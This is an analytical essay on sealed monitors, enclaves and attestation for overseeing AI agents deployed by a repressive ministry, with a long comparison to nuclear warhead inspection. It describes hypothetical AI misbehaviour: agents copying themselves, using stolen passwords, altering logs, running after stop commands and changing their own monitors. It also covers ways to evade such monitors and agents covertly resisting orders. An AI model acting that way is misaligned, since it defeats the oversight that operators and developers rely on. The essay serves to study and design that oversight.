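Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer can install a model on a customer's own computers without letting the customer copy it. For *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues built software that lets users check that an AI agent's answer went through a safety filter. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) examines whether enclaves could help enforce an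 agreement between governments. It came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on international limits on dangerous AI. None of these papers deals with a repressive ministry, so the design that follows combines them.

### From approved code to outgoing report

The system would work in six steps:

1. Both sides approve the code. The developer writes a program that loads the model, runs the agent and monitors it. The ministry's engineers read the source code to check that it sends out no names, and the developer makes sure that it cannot leak the weights. Each side then compiles the program and compares hashes, because a party that controlled the only build could add something to it.
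2. The ministry starts the program in an enclave on its own machine, and the chip signs an attestation of what it loaded.
3. The developer releases the key. It has already delivered the model in encrypted form, so the ministry holds a file that it cannot use. The enclave sends its attestation to the developer's key server, along with a public key that it has just created. If the attestation matches the approved code, the server sends back the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
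4. Every instruction, search and login passes through the monitor on its way to or from the agent.
5. The enclave sends out reports in the agreed format and nothing else.
6. At regular intervals, the enclave adds an entry to a tamper-evident log, recording that the monitor ran and how much computing it covered.

Each entry in such a log usually includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone deleted or changed Tuesday's entry, the hash in Wednesday's entry would no longer match. The ministry could still switch everything off, but a recipient with a copy of the log would see the gap.

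In the invented case, the monitor would compare the tax clerk's password with the list of passwords issued to the agent, find no match and report the fault. It would not send the official's instruction or the forty names outside the enclave.

The log has the same weakness as other metadata, since an hourly record of computing would reveal which nights the ministry was busy. A daily entry recording only that the monitor ran would hide this, but would be much less useful for checking whether the ministry had used unmonitored machines.

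Gloria Z suggests adding a stage in which a second sealed AI system receives the flagged material and decides what to do about it. In the ministry's case, the second system could read the official's instruction and report the login only if the official had not approved it. The ministry would then have to let a language model that had read the petition decide what to report.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

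Jin and colleagues tested part of this design. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud, with one filter that looked for harmful text and another that checked facts. To see whether the user's check would detect cheating, they altered the filter's code in 10 runs, the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. It detected every change. The enclave slowed the filters and the agent by 25 to 38 per cent. The rented machine cost about 18 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

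These costs are a poor guide to those of running a large model in a ministry's data centre, because the language models ran outside the enclave, which contacted them over the internet. The experiment also relied on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

More importantly, the harmful-text filter caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in a public set of conversations, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. The attestations were just as valid when the filter was wrong, so Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

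A monitor that compares passwords with a list should make far fewer mistakes, but it depends on a list that the ministry supplies and the enclave cannot verify. An official who wanted to stop embarrassing reports could add every password in the tax office to the list. The monitor would then run exactly as approved and never report another stolen password. The developer could ask for an alert whenever the list grew, but an honest ministry would also trigger that alert each time it gave the agent new work.

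Someone might also change the software after the chip has measured it, as Trask and colleagues warned. Gloria Z adds that a monitor can be present at launch but never run. One remedy is to remove everything from the operating system that the model does not need, such as tools for logging in remotely or installing programs. Another is to start with a small program that enforces the approved settings before anything else can run.

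Jin and colleagues warn that the agent itself might bypass the filter if it can run its own commands inside the enclave. They suggest letting the developer add only text instructions after the measurement. That would be hard for a ministry whose agent has to operate other software. It would be safer to put the monitor in a separate enclave that the agent cannot enter.

### The key as leverage

The third step gives the developer some control after delivery, which it would not have with an ordinary copy of a model. An enclave's memory is erased when it stops, so the ministry needs the key again after every restart. The developer can refuse to provide it if the attestation shows altered code or if the reports have stopped arriving. If the developer finds a flaw in one version of the monitor, it can deny keys to every machine still running that version.

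However, an enclave that already has the key could keep running for months. To keep its leverage, the developer would have to write the approved program so that it stopped after, for example, 30 days and needed the key again.

The location of the key server also matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options: the developer's account with a cloud company, a machine the developer owns, and the enclave itself. If the server is inside the enclave, the key never has to leave it, and they read a RAND report on protecting model weights as effectively requiring this for the most dangerous models. But here the enclave is in the ministry's building, so the ministry could restart the model whenever it liked unless the code also required the developer's consent each time. A developer that wanted leverage would probably keep the key server on its own premises, despite the extra work of securing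 the server and the connection to it.

For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs the key. The ministry's agent could then be out of service until someone in another country approved a restart. The Pentagon's Emil Michael accused Anthropic of having this kind of power over military operations, and Anthropic answered in court that it could not shut Claude down once the model was running. With a sealed monitor, a developer could no longer give that answer. The ministry might demand a long expiry period or a spare key in a neutral country, but either would weaken the developer's threat.

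If the network had no internet connection, the enclave could not contact the key server. A courier could instead carry the attestation out and the encrypted key back in. This would be slow but workable if the ministry restarted the machine only once a month.

Even if the key works as intended, it only forces the ministry to run the monitor. If the agent behaves well while compiling forty files a night on dissidents, the developer will see a clean record and renew the key.

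### Machines that the monitor never sees

An attestation covers only one enclave. The machine that runs it could also run a second enclave with a different program, and neither could inspect the other's contents. Gloria Z calls the difference between checking one program and checking everything a chip does "the gaping hole in this plan".

The key solves part of this problem. A second enclave cannot load the developer's model without it, so if the weights have not leaked, the developer can be fairly confident that nobody is running that model without the monitor. The developer still learns nothing about other models in the same building. Completeness, as defined at the start, is much harder to establish because it covers all of an operator's AI use.

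Gloria Z gives a rough estimate of how much a small omission could hide. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its owner accounts for 99 per cent of them and secretly uses the rest:

- 1 per cent of 10,000 GPUs is 100 GPUs.
- Together they perform 100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- To perform 10²⁴ operations, they need 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

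Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. MIRI's proposed treaty sets 10²⁴ as its "strict threshold", so a government that hid one chip in a hundred could reach it within four months. The estimate assumes the chips always run at full speed, which they would not do in practice.

Compiling files on dissidents takes far less computing. Suppose the ministry's hidden model has 100 billion parameters, or weights, and processes 100,000 tokens for each file. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for every token. Forty files would take 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the total in the treaty example. One GPU could do this in 13 minutes at full speed, or in a little over two hours at a tenth of that speed.

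Research on verifying AI agreements mostly leaves out activity on this scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the AI work that a government declares from finding undeclared work in known or secret data centres. It covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly so that inspectors do not intrude on smaller users. This limit is sensible for a treaty on the most powerful models, but it means that an inspection could find a government fully compliant while one unreported machine worked through a list of petitioners.

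Researchers have suggested several ways to find hidden computing:

- An inspector could measure a building's electricity use and network traffic, and compare them with the declared work.
- The inspector could ask a chip for a quick calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared model is in its memory. A chip that was busy with another model would answer too late.
- The inspector could also pick declared jobs at random and run them again in an enclave, to make sure that the ministry had not exaggerated how much computing they used.

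All of these would work better against a hundred hidden GPUs than against one, and a single GPU could be in an ordinary office. Measuring electricity and traffic would also show when the ministry was busy, so better evidence of completeness would again reveal more about its activity.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud companies' usage and billing records as ready for monitoring today, but notes that they do not cover machines on a customer's own premises, so they do not help with a government's own data centre. Chips that count their own operations could fill the gap. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use.

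Machines hidden from the monitor are a bigger problem for someone who wants to hold the ministry to account than for a developer who wants to fix faults in the model. If the model tends to steal passwords, it will probably also do so during routine work, where the monitor will report it. The developer can then fix the model without knowing what runs on the hidden machines.

### Trusting the chip from both sides

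Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to block software attacks, and the protection is weaker against an owner who has physical access to the chip. Commercial data centres use locked cages and cameras to deter dishonest employees, but in a ministry's data centre the cages and cameras belong to the party that the developer distrusts. In a post, Gloria Z considers today's enclaves unacceptably vulnerable for a treaty between hostile states, although fixable in principle. The post also describes a large commercial market for private AI services that run in enclaves, but warns that companies gain little by making the enclaves strong enough to resist a government.

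Ansari thinks tampering with the hardware need not be impossible, as long as it leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works to a similar standard. This would be enough for the monitor's reports, because a developer that saw a broken seal would know to stop trusting them. But it would not adequately protect the weights, because the ministry might already have a usable copy of the model by the time the developer saw the evidence. The key would then no longer give the developer any leverage. A cautious developer might therefore offer the ministry only an older model whose loss it could tolerate.

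The ministry would have to trust a chip maker that is probably foreign. China's internet regulator raised this problem publicly on 31 July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over concerns that its chips could be tracked, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. In the official statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator told NVIDIA to supply documents and explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20, a less powerful chip that it sold in China under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and unnamed American experts who had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The quoted passages do not describe any back door that the regulator had found.

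NVIDIA denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that its chips should never have such features. Within two weeks, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Security may not have been the main reason. By May 2026 Beijing was blocking sales of both the H20 and the more powerful H200, and had added an NVIDIA gaming chip to its customs blacklist. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, a Romanian report that draws on the Financial Times, says that China wanted to support its own chip makers while they caught up. Not every Chinese institution avoided NVIDIA's chips. Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist,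 records show* describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to the military bought two H200s through a Chinese supplier. The episode is good evidence that a government will treat foreign chips as a security issue, but it doesn't show how much security fears, rather than industrial policy, determined what China bought.

A sealed monitor would give such a government more to object to. China's regulator complained about technology for shutting chips down remotely, and a developer that can refuse the key after a restart has nearly the same power. Unlike with a secret back door, the ministry would know about this power in advance and could read the code behind it, but that may not matter to an official who has just banned foreign chips from government work.

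Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a system for rival states that would never trust the same chip. It would work roughly like this in the ministry:

1. A simple device copies the traffic between the ministry's AI servers and the rest of its network. It sends hashes of that traffic to the recipient but keeps the text inside the building.
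2. The ministry stores the text.
3. The recipient later picks some of the hashes at random and asks the ministry to account for them.
4. In a sealed room, the ministry feeds the matching text into two computers, one that it trusts and one that the recipient trusts. Both check the hashes, repeat the AI's work and look for violations.
5. If the two computers agree, the agreed result leaves the room. If they disagree, no result comes out and an investigation begins.

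The ministry cannot substitute a harmless text afterwards, because the hash would not match. The ministry also sees an exact copy of everything the recipient's computer sends out. Both sides would inspect only simple parts such as optical fibres and splitters, and Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than a tenth as much as the monitored hardware.

The scheme requires a ministry to keep the full text for as long as the recipient may ask about it. This is a serious drawback for an interior minister who fears rivals or future prosecutors, because the archive could be used to convict him. A monitor in an enclave could instead check the text and then delete it.

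Cankaya also points out that when any sealed monitor's check fails, the failed hash looks the same whether someone cheated or a machine malfunctioned. If the recipient always accepts a malfunction as an excuse, cheating becomes safe, but if it treats every error as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations. A ministry that joined would be promising to reveal more whenever a check failed, and might eventually have to show investigators the petition.

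### Running an open model with no monitor

A ministry that rejects these conditions can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, and run it on its own machines with no key server and no outgoing reports. The Chinese influence operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 already used locally run models alongside ChatGPT. According to Mint's *US Select Committee alleges Nvidia's AI tech is ‘powering Chinese military’*, American lawmakers cited a research report, based on procurement documents, that found China's armed forces using domestic systems including DeepSeek, which is open-weight.

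In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to govern AI models in use. Fifteen of them rely on technology that companies already sell or operate, but he rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. He also cited work suggesting that rules relying on large cloud companies would leave open-weight models ungoverned.

The ministry would give up some performance by using an open-weight model, because the best ones still trail the best closed models. A closed model might be clearly better at planning a long operation or breaking into a well-defended network, but searching and summarising police records is easier, and an older open model may well do it adequately. The sealed monitor would therefore appeal to the ministry most for its most demanding projects, where a capable agent could also do the most damage if it went wrong, and least for routine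 surveillance.

If the ministry refuses an outside monitor, it could still write its own password check, run it beside an open model and keep the alerts to itself. It would lose the developer's help, because the developer would never hear about faults and so could not fix them in the next version. For a ministry with competent engineers, complete secrecy may matter much more than that help.

A government could also use a closed model under a sealed monitor for tax administration or cyber defence, and an open model for the petition. The developer could then cite the monitor's reports in good faith as evidence that the system worked.

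### Asking the monitor about repression

The design does not limit the monitor to detecting faults. Gloria Z mentions in passing that outsiders could use the same method to verify that a government is not misusing AI for surveillance. An auditor would check that every approved machine ran software that looked for prohibited surveillance, without needing to read any of the government's data.

In the ministry, this would mean adding an event to the list that the monitor reports. The list would include "agent compiled a file on a person because they signed a petition" as well as "agent used a password not issued to it". The new event is harder to detect, because the software has to judge what a file is for. But a language model that can compile such files can probably recognise many of them. The monitor would still cover only the monitored machines, so a clean report could never show that the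 government had stopped its surveillance.

The ministry would refuse to approve that code, but its refusal would be informative because a developer that can offer both versions chooses which one to install. If the developer supplies a monitor that reports stolen passwords but not files on dissidents, it can no longer claim that confidentiality made it technically impossible to look for repression. It could still argue that the ministry would otherwise have used an open model, and that some monitoring is better than none.

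Readers who commented on the post raised the opposite objection. One compared the proposal with systems that keep children off parts of the internet while supposedly protecting everyone's privacy. In this reader's view, people who care about privacy soon lose control of such systems to agencies that want to spy, because a harmless monitor is easy to turn into an intrusive one. Another pointed out that companies have spent decades using similar hardware to restrict what customers can do with their own devices.

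A third reader was more sympathetic to the aim and imagined chips that would run only approved software, much as an iPhone accepts only apps that Apple has approved. Such chips would largely solve the problem of hidden machines, but they would also give whoever approved the software control over every AI system in the country. The reader acknowledged that an authority might use this power to suppress criticism of the government.

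The sealed design partly addresses the first objection. Any change to the monitor's code changes its hash, so nobody can secretly replace the password check with a search for dissidents as long as the attestation works. This protects a developer, which can withhold the key when it sees an unfamiliar hash. It does much less for a newspaper that is legally required to use the government's monitor, because its editors might notice that the code had changed but could not refuse to run it.

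Gloria Z shares the readers' worry and counts the loss of privacy in the name of AI safety among the worst possible outcomes, but expects encrypted systems to make it less likely. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting the monitoring, for example by applying it only to very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The first limit would exempt a newspaper with a few machines, but also the single GPU used to compile the files on the petitioners.

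## Nuclear warhead inspection and what an anomaly report must contain

A sealed monitor in the ministry's data centre has to give the developer accurate information about the agent without revealing anything about the petition. Weapons scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. If a country promises to dismantle its nuclear warheads, an inspector needs to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead, but cannot look inside because the design could help other countries build or improve weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this kind of conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness it needs to prove its compliance would make it less secure.

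Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem by verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers instead of warheads. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled nuclear weapons. The evidence on warhead inspection therefore comes from laboratories and exercises, in which nobody had a real warhead to hide.

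### A red light or a green light

An *information barrier* is a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began building one together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains how it works. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a sealed container. Software compares them with the energies expected from the material the host says is inside. The device then shows a green light if they match or a red light if they don't, and deletes the data.

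The two countries tested it in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise with invented countries and reversed roles. Norwegians played the hosts, who were dismantling a nuclear bomb called Odin, and Britons played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium so that nobody could reveal weapons secrets by accident. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the bomb moved through the building, and each time it confirmed the declared material. They also sealed doors and containers with glitter set in glue, which formed a pattern that nobody could copy. At the end, the inspectors were highly confident that nobody had swapped the bomb, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had leaked.

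However, the inspectors could not confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. The barrier could only test what the hosts had declared, and a green light meant that the container held the right kind of material but did not prove that it held a weapon. The sealed monitor has the same problem, because it cannot confirm that the ministry gave an honest list of passwords or that the machine does the ministry's real work.

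A later exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment with Norwegians as the inspectors, went less well. The British hosts had orders to put security first and not to volunteer information. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the inspectors received no building plans and no details of how the containers were made. They could not work out how someone might smuggle material out or fool the detector, and they left unsure what part the building played in the dismantling. If a ministry refused to describe its network, the developer would similarly be unable to tell how an agent might get around the monitor.

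The device has since been tested on real plutonium, at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and with standard samples in 2014. It checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, without showing the ratio. After the first tests the team changed the analysis to improve its accuracy, and in 2015 it still described the device as a research tool. The team published the method, and researchers in Norway, most of them from institutions that had taken part in the project, later re-examined it. *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) reported discrepancies in how the software interpreted the gamma-ray data and found that the device's designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. These were honest mistakes in a device that both sides had designed together, so a ministry and a developer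 should expect mistakes in their monitor too.

### What the host and the inspector each have to check

The host and the inspector both have to trust an information barrier, but they need different assurances. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* uses the field's terms for these. *Certification* is the host's check that the device leaks nothing secret. *Authentication* is the inspector's check that the device works as designed and displays genuine measurements. Authentication is necessary because the host usually keeps the device before an inspection and has time to tamper with it.

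The two checks conflict. The host wants to keep the device after it has measured a warhead, because some trace of the data may remain. The inspector wants to take it home and take it apart. The British and Norwegian designers built their device from separate modules, so that the inspector could pick a module before the inspection, have the host replace it, and take the original away to examine. Even after use, the inspector could examine everything except the module that had processed the data. In the 2009 exercise, the hosts supplied all the equipment used in the dismantling area, and nobody authenticated it.

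Modern electronics make both checks harder. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a digital chip may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small to show up in X-rays. Somebody could hide a transmitter or a false result among them. Kowitt's team therefore built a barrier without digital chips, using about 500 ordinary components such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open.

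Their device fires neutrons through the object. Each form of uranium absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival times show what the object contains. A full record of those times would reveal too much, so the circuit counts neutrons in only two short periods, one when uranium-235 absorbs them strongly and one when it does not. The inspector sees only the two totals. The raw signal passes through only 15 of the components. The host also adds a sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness, so the totals don't reveal what the object alone would absorb.

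Kowitt and colleagues tested the device on highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the warhead, and on depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of about six times the measurement uncertainty. The test objects were simple plates, and the experiment did not include fakes of the right material in the wrong shape. Someone could still swap a component during manufacture or shipping. One precaution is for the inspector to supply several copies of the device and for the host to take all but two apart. With *n* copies, Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at no more than 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten copies.

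That precaution would not work well for an enclave. The ministry could buy ten chips and cut eight open, but what it was looking for would be too small to find, and a back door in the chip's design would be in all ten. The lesson of keeping the secret in as few places as possible still applies. If the designer puts the password check at the point where the agent logs in to other systems, the petition does not pass through the check, and the ministry has only a short program to certify.

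### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted an inspection in which the measuring device never records the secret, leaving nothing to hide afterwards. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a *zero-knowledge proof* shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They presented an early version in 2012 and the full version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

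They explain the principle with marbles. Alice has two small bags of 30 marbles and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him the number. In private, she prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles into both buckets. Bob opens nine pairs of his choice and finds the buckets in each pair match, so he can be fairly sure the tenth pair matches too. Alice empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob then counts 5,342 marbles in each, he knows the bags were equal, but not whether they held 30 marbles or 300.

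For warheads, the inspector needs one that is certainly genuine, perhaps taken from a missile of the inspector's choice. The method then compares other objects with it:

1. The host works out in private how many neutrons each detector would count behind a genuine warhead.
2. The host loads each detector with the missing number. If the agreed total is 1,000 and a detector would count 300 behind a thick part of the warhead, the host preloads 700. Behind a thin part that lets 800 through, the preload is 200.
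3. The inspector chooses at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the genuine warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
4. The neutron source runs, and both sides read the totals.

If both objects are genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000 and the inspector sees a flat, uninformative picture. If a fake lets through 450 neutrons at a spot where the real warhead lets through 300, the detector at that spot ends at about 1,150.

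Because the choice is random, a host who prepares one set of detectors to suit the fake has an even chance, with two objects, of that set ending up behind the wrong one. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five, since a cheating host would have to be lucky in every round.

The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, then tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no electronics to tamper with. They tested one matching pattern and four fakes:

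| Object under test | Result |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | Flat apart from random noise |
| Left and right swapped | Clearly different |
| One steel cube added | Clearly different |
| One steel cube removed | Clearly different |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | Probably different (P = 0.013) |

A P value of 0.013 means that chance alone would produce a result at least this unusual about once in 77 tests of a genuine object. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test after such a result. Their experiment used simple objects, one viewing angle and one neutron energy, so it demonstrates the principle but provides little evidence of how well the method would detect a well-designed fake warhead.

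Nobody could preload the "negative" of an AI agent's week, because no reference copy exists of what the agent should do on a new task. An anomaly report has to rely on the older approach, in which both sides agree on a few properties and test for those. Its main weakness, Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn, is that the host then knows exactly which kinds of cheating the test will miss. An AI agent might learn this too. An agent that had read about the password check could ask the tax clerk to get its account added to the list, and the monitor would find nothing wrong.

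### Which faults can be judged without the purpose

The properties have to be ones that a monitor can test without information about what the ministry wants. Six commonly discussed kinds of misbehaviour differ a good deal in this respect:

| Behaviour | What the monitor compares | What it needs to know about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies itself elsewhere | The destination with a list of approved machines | Nothing, if the list is current |
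| It uses credentials it was not given | The login with a list of issued credentials | Very little |
| It tampers with logs | The log with an earlier hash of it | Nothing |
| It deceives someone | Its statements with the facts | Whether the ministry wanted the deception |
| It exceeds its instructions | Its actions with the instruction | The whole instruction |
| It harms people | The effects with what the ministry intended | Who they are and what the ministry wants done to them |

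The first three are only nearly independent of purpose. If an official types "use the clerk's login, it's in the old document" and the agent does so, it is following instructions, but a monitor that hasn't read the instruction would still report a fault. The two sides could agree in advance that only the list counts as permission, so an official who wants the agent to use a new login would have to add it there. The list also reveals a little, because it shows which databases the agent can enter, but it can stay inside the enclave.

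Deception is much harder for the monitor to recognise as a fault. The agent may lie because the ministry ordered it to pose as a sympathiser in the petitioners' chat group, but it is at fault if it tells an official that it searched all the tax records when it skipped half of them. The monitor could tell these apart only by reading what the official asked for. Harm is harder still, because a file that gets a petitioner fired has done what the ministry wanted. A monitor that reported such harm would reveal the ministry's intended use of the agent.

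A monitor in an enclave could read the instruction without revealing it, so the last three kinds could technically be judged. But this would require a language model, which the ministry would be reluctant to approve and whose judgments the developer could not check.

The list method leaves out much of what worries AI safety researchers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators of loss of control. Unauthorised resource acquisition fits the method well, and self-preserving behaviour fits it in part, since a monitor can see that an agent kept running after a stop command. Scheming, manipulation, deception and the pursuit of a wrong goal fit poorly because they depend on what the operator wanted. The seventh, gradual drift in behaviour, might show up if the monitor asked the model the same harmless test questions every month and compared the answers. The method is still useful because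 a scheming agent would probably need access or secrecy at some point, and might steal a password or alter a log to get it, but the method would miss an agent that did all its damage within its permissions.

### When the agent refuses a repressive order

If the official asks for the forty files and the agent declines, the ministry would call the refusal a malfunction, while the developer might call it a safeguard. It may also be the petitioners' only protection.

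A monitor of obedience, which compared the instruction with what the agent did, would report that the agent had failed to follow instructions. The developer would not see the instruction, only that its model had failed 400 times in a month for one customer, and it would normally respond by training the next version to refuse less. The official could see the refusal on the screen without a monitor, but the ministry needs the developer to change a closed model. A blind report of disobedience would get the ministry that help without the developer learning what the model had refused to do.

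If the report had a separate category for refusals on ethical grounds, the developer would be warned but would also learn that the ministry had asked for something objectionable, so the ministry would never approve the category. The safest course is to leave refusals out of the report. A ministry that wants a refusal fixed could then complain to the developer in the ordinary way, and the developer could ask to see the request.

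Covert resistance is a harder case. The agent might pretend to search and hand over empty files, email a warning to the petitioners, or delete the files and then the log of the deletion. A monitor with the lists described above would miss the empty files but catch the altered log, and it would also catch the email if it checked outgoing connections. The monitor would therefore sometimes expose an agent that was protecting people from the state.

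Reporting altered logs whatever the motive, and never reporting open refusals, seems more defensible than letting an agent carry on when it alters logs to stop a ministry. Such an agent would be acting on its own guess about who is in the right, often from a few documents that somebody may have forged. The same model may also work in a hospital or a tax office, where staff need to trust its records. Open refusal does not have this problem, because people can see it and argue about it. Some petitioners would be worse off under this rule, and some people would object that in a country without independent courts nobody else will stop the ministry.

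### A report with nineteen possible values

A report built on these principles could have six categories. Three come from the table, and three more work in the same way:

1. The agent copied itself to a machine outside the approved list.
2. It used a credential that nobody had issued to it.
3. It altered or deleted a log.
4. It kept running after a stop command.
5. It connected to a computer outside the approved list.
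6. It changed its own permissions or the monitor's settings.

The severity levels also must not depend on what the ministry uses the agent for. If a level depended on how sensitive the stolen data was, it would reveal what the ministry had been looking at. Level 1 could mean that the agent tried and failed, level 2 that it succeeded once, and level 3 that it succeeded repeatedly. The enclave would send one report a week, giving the category and level of the worst event, or "nothing found".

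The number of possible reports limits how much can leak. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely:

- Six categories with three levels give 18 reports, and "nothing found" makes 19.
- One report can carry at most log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 bits.
- Over a year, 52 reports can carry at most 52 × 4.25 ≈ 221 bits.

This limit holds even if the monitor is malicious. Suppose a foreign intelligence service had hidden code in it that used the 19 values as a cipher. A letter takes about 4.7 bits, so a year of weekly reports could spell out 47 letters, enough for three or four names. Forty names of 12 letters each would take about ten years. An honest monitor would reveal far less, because most reports would be the same. If 19 in 20 reports were "nothing found", the average report would carry about half a bit.

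The limit fails if the monitor can choose when to send the report. A week has 168 hours, and choosing one of them can convey up to 7.4 bits, more than the report itself. The monitor therefore has to send the report at a fixed time every week, even when there is nothing to report.

A few bits can still reveal a lot to a recipient who already has a suspicion, because the limit restricts only the number of possible messages, and the recipient can combine them with other information. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks it equally likely that the ministry does or does not use its agent against demonstrators. In an ordinary week, there is a 5 per cent chance that the report contains a password fault. The chance is 40 per cent in a week when officials rush the agent through unfamiliar databases, as they would to use it against demonstrators. A banned demonstration takes place, and that week's report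 contains a password fault. Such a fault is eight times as likely if the ministry used the agent against the demonstrators, so the analyst's estimate should rise from 50 to 89 per cent. If the report for the week of the next demonstration also contains one, the estimate should rise to more than 98 per cent.

The hosts in the 2009 warhead exercise similarly found that individually harmless answers could become sensitive when inspectors combined them. They suggested that a host should agree to requests only in principle until it had seen all of them.

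Delay would help, because a developer that received a single report every three months could not match a fault to a particular demonstration. The ministry could still receive its own alerts at once and stop the agent. The developer could wait, since it mainly needs to know what to repair in the next version. The delay would do more damage if the fault was spreading to other customers, and it would give a ministry that wanted to conceal a serious incident three months to do so.

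### A thousand alarms and five real faults

The report assumes that the monitor's alarms are correct, which becomes a serious problem when faults are rare. Suppose the ministry's agent takes one million actions a week, counting every search, login and file it opens, and five of them are real faults. The monitor detects 90 per cent of real faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless actions. In an average week:

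- It catches 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 real faults.
- It raises 0.001 × 999,995 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.
- The share of alarms that are real is 4.5 ÷ 1,004.5, or 0.45 per cent.

The monitor raises no alarm on 99.9 per cent of harmless actions, but only about 1 alarm in 223 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 harmless actions to about one in 222,000.

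A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would be good for a monitor that used a language model to judge each action. When Jin and colleagues put a filter in an enclave, 41 per cent of its alarms were false, on a test set in which unsafe examples were surely far more common than five in a million. Comparing actions with a list would produce fewer false alarms, but there would still be some, because an administrator might issue a password a day before updating the list, or clear out old logs to save space. Even one false alarm per 100,000 actions would mean ten a week, about twice the number of real faults that the monitor caught.

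These alarms would also make the weekly report much less useful. With a thousand of them, no week would ever end with "nothing found", and the worst event reported would almost always be a false alarm. Someone would have to sort the alarms before the report went out, which usually means reading what the agent was doing and why. At five minutes each, this would take about 84 hours a week, the work of two engineers. In the warhead experiments, researchers could repeat a measurement when the result was doubtful. An investigator cannot repeat the event that set off an alarm at a ministry, so they would have to read the official's instruction to the agent.

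### Who reads the text behind an alarm

The ministry's own engineers could sort the alerts. They can already see the instruction, so nothing new would leak, and they know which logins are routine. But they could also dismiss a real fault as a false alarm, and the developer could not tell. Even honest reviewers make this mistake, as when OpenAI's staff traced the alert of 27 June to a test run and saw no need to stop the run.

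The developer could test the reviewers by having the monitor insert false alarms, perhaps ten a week, each describing a theft that never happened, and count how many the ministry's engineers dismissed. Philippe and colleagues' protocol includes a similar check, in which the inspector picks some detectors after the measurement and exposes them again to check that they work. Planted alarms would catch lazy reviewers more reliably than dishonest ones, who might recognise an alarm as fake if they found no trace of the theft in their own systems.

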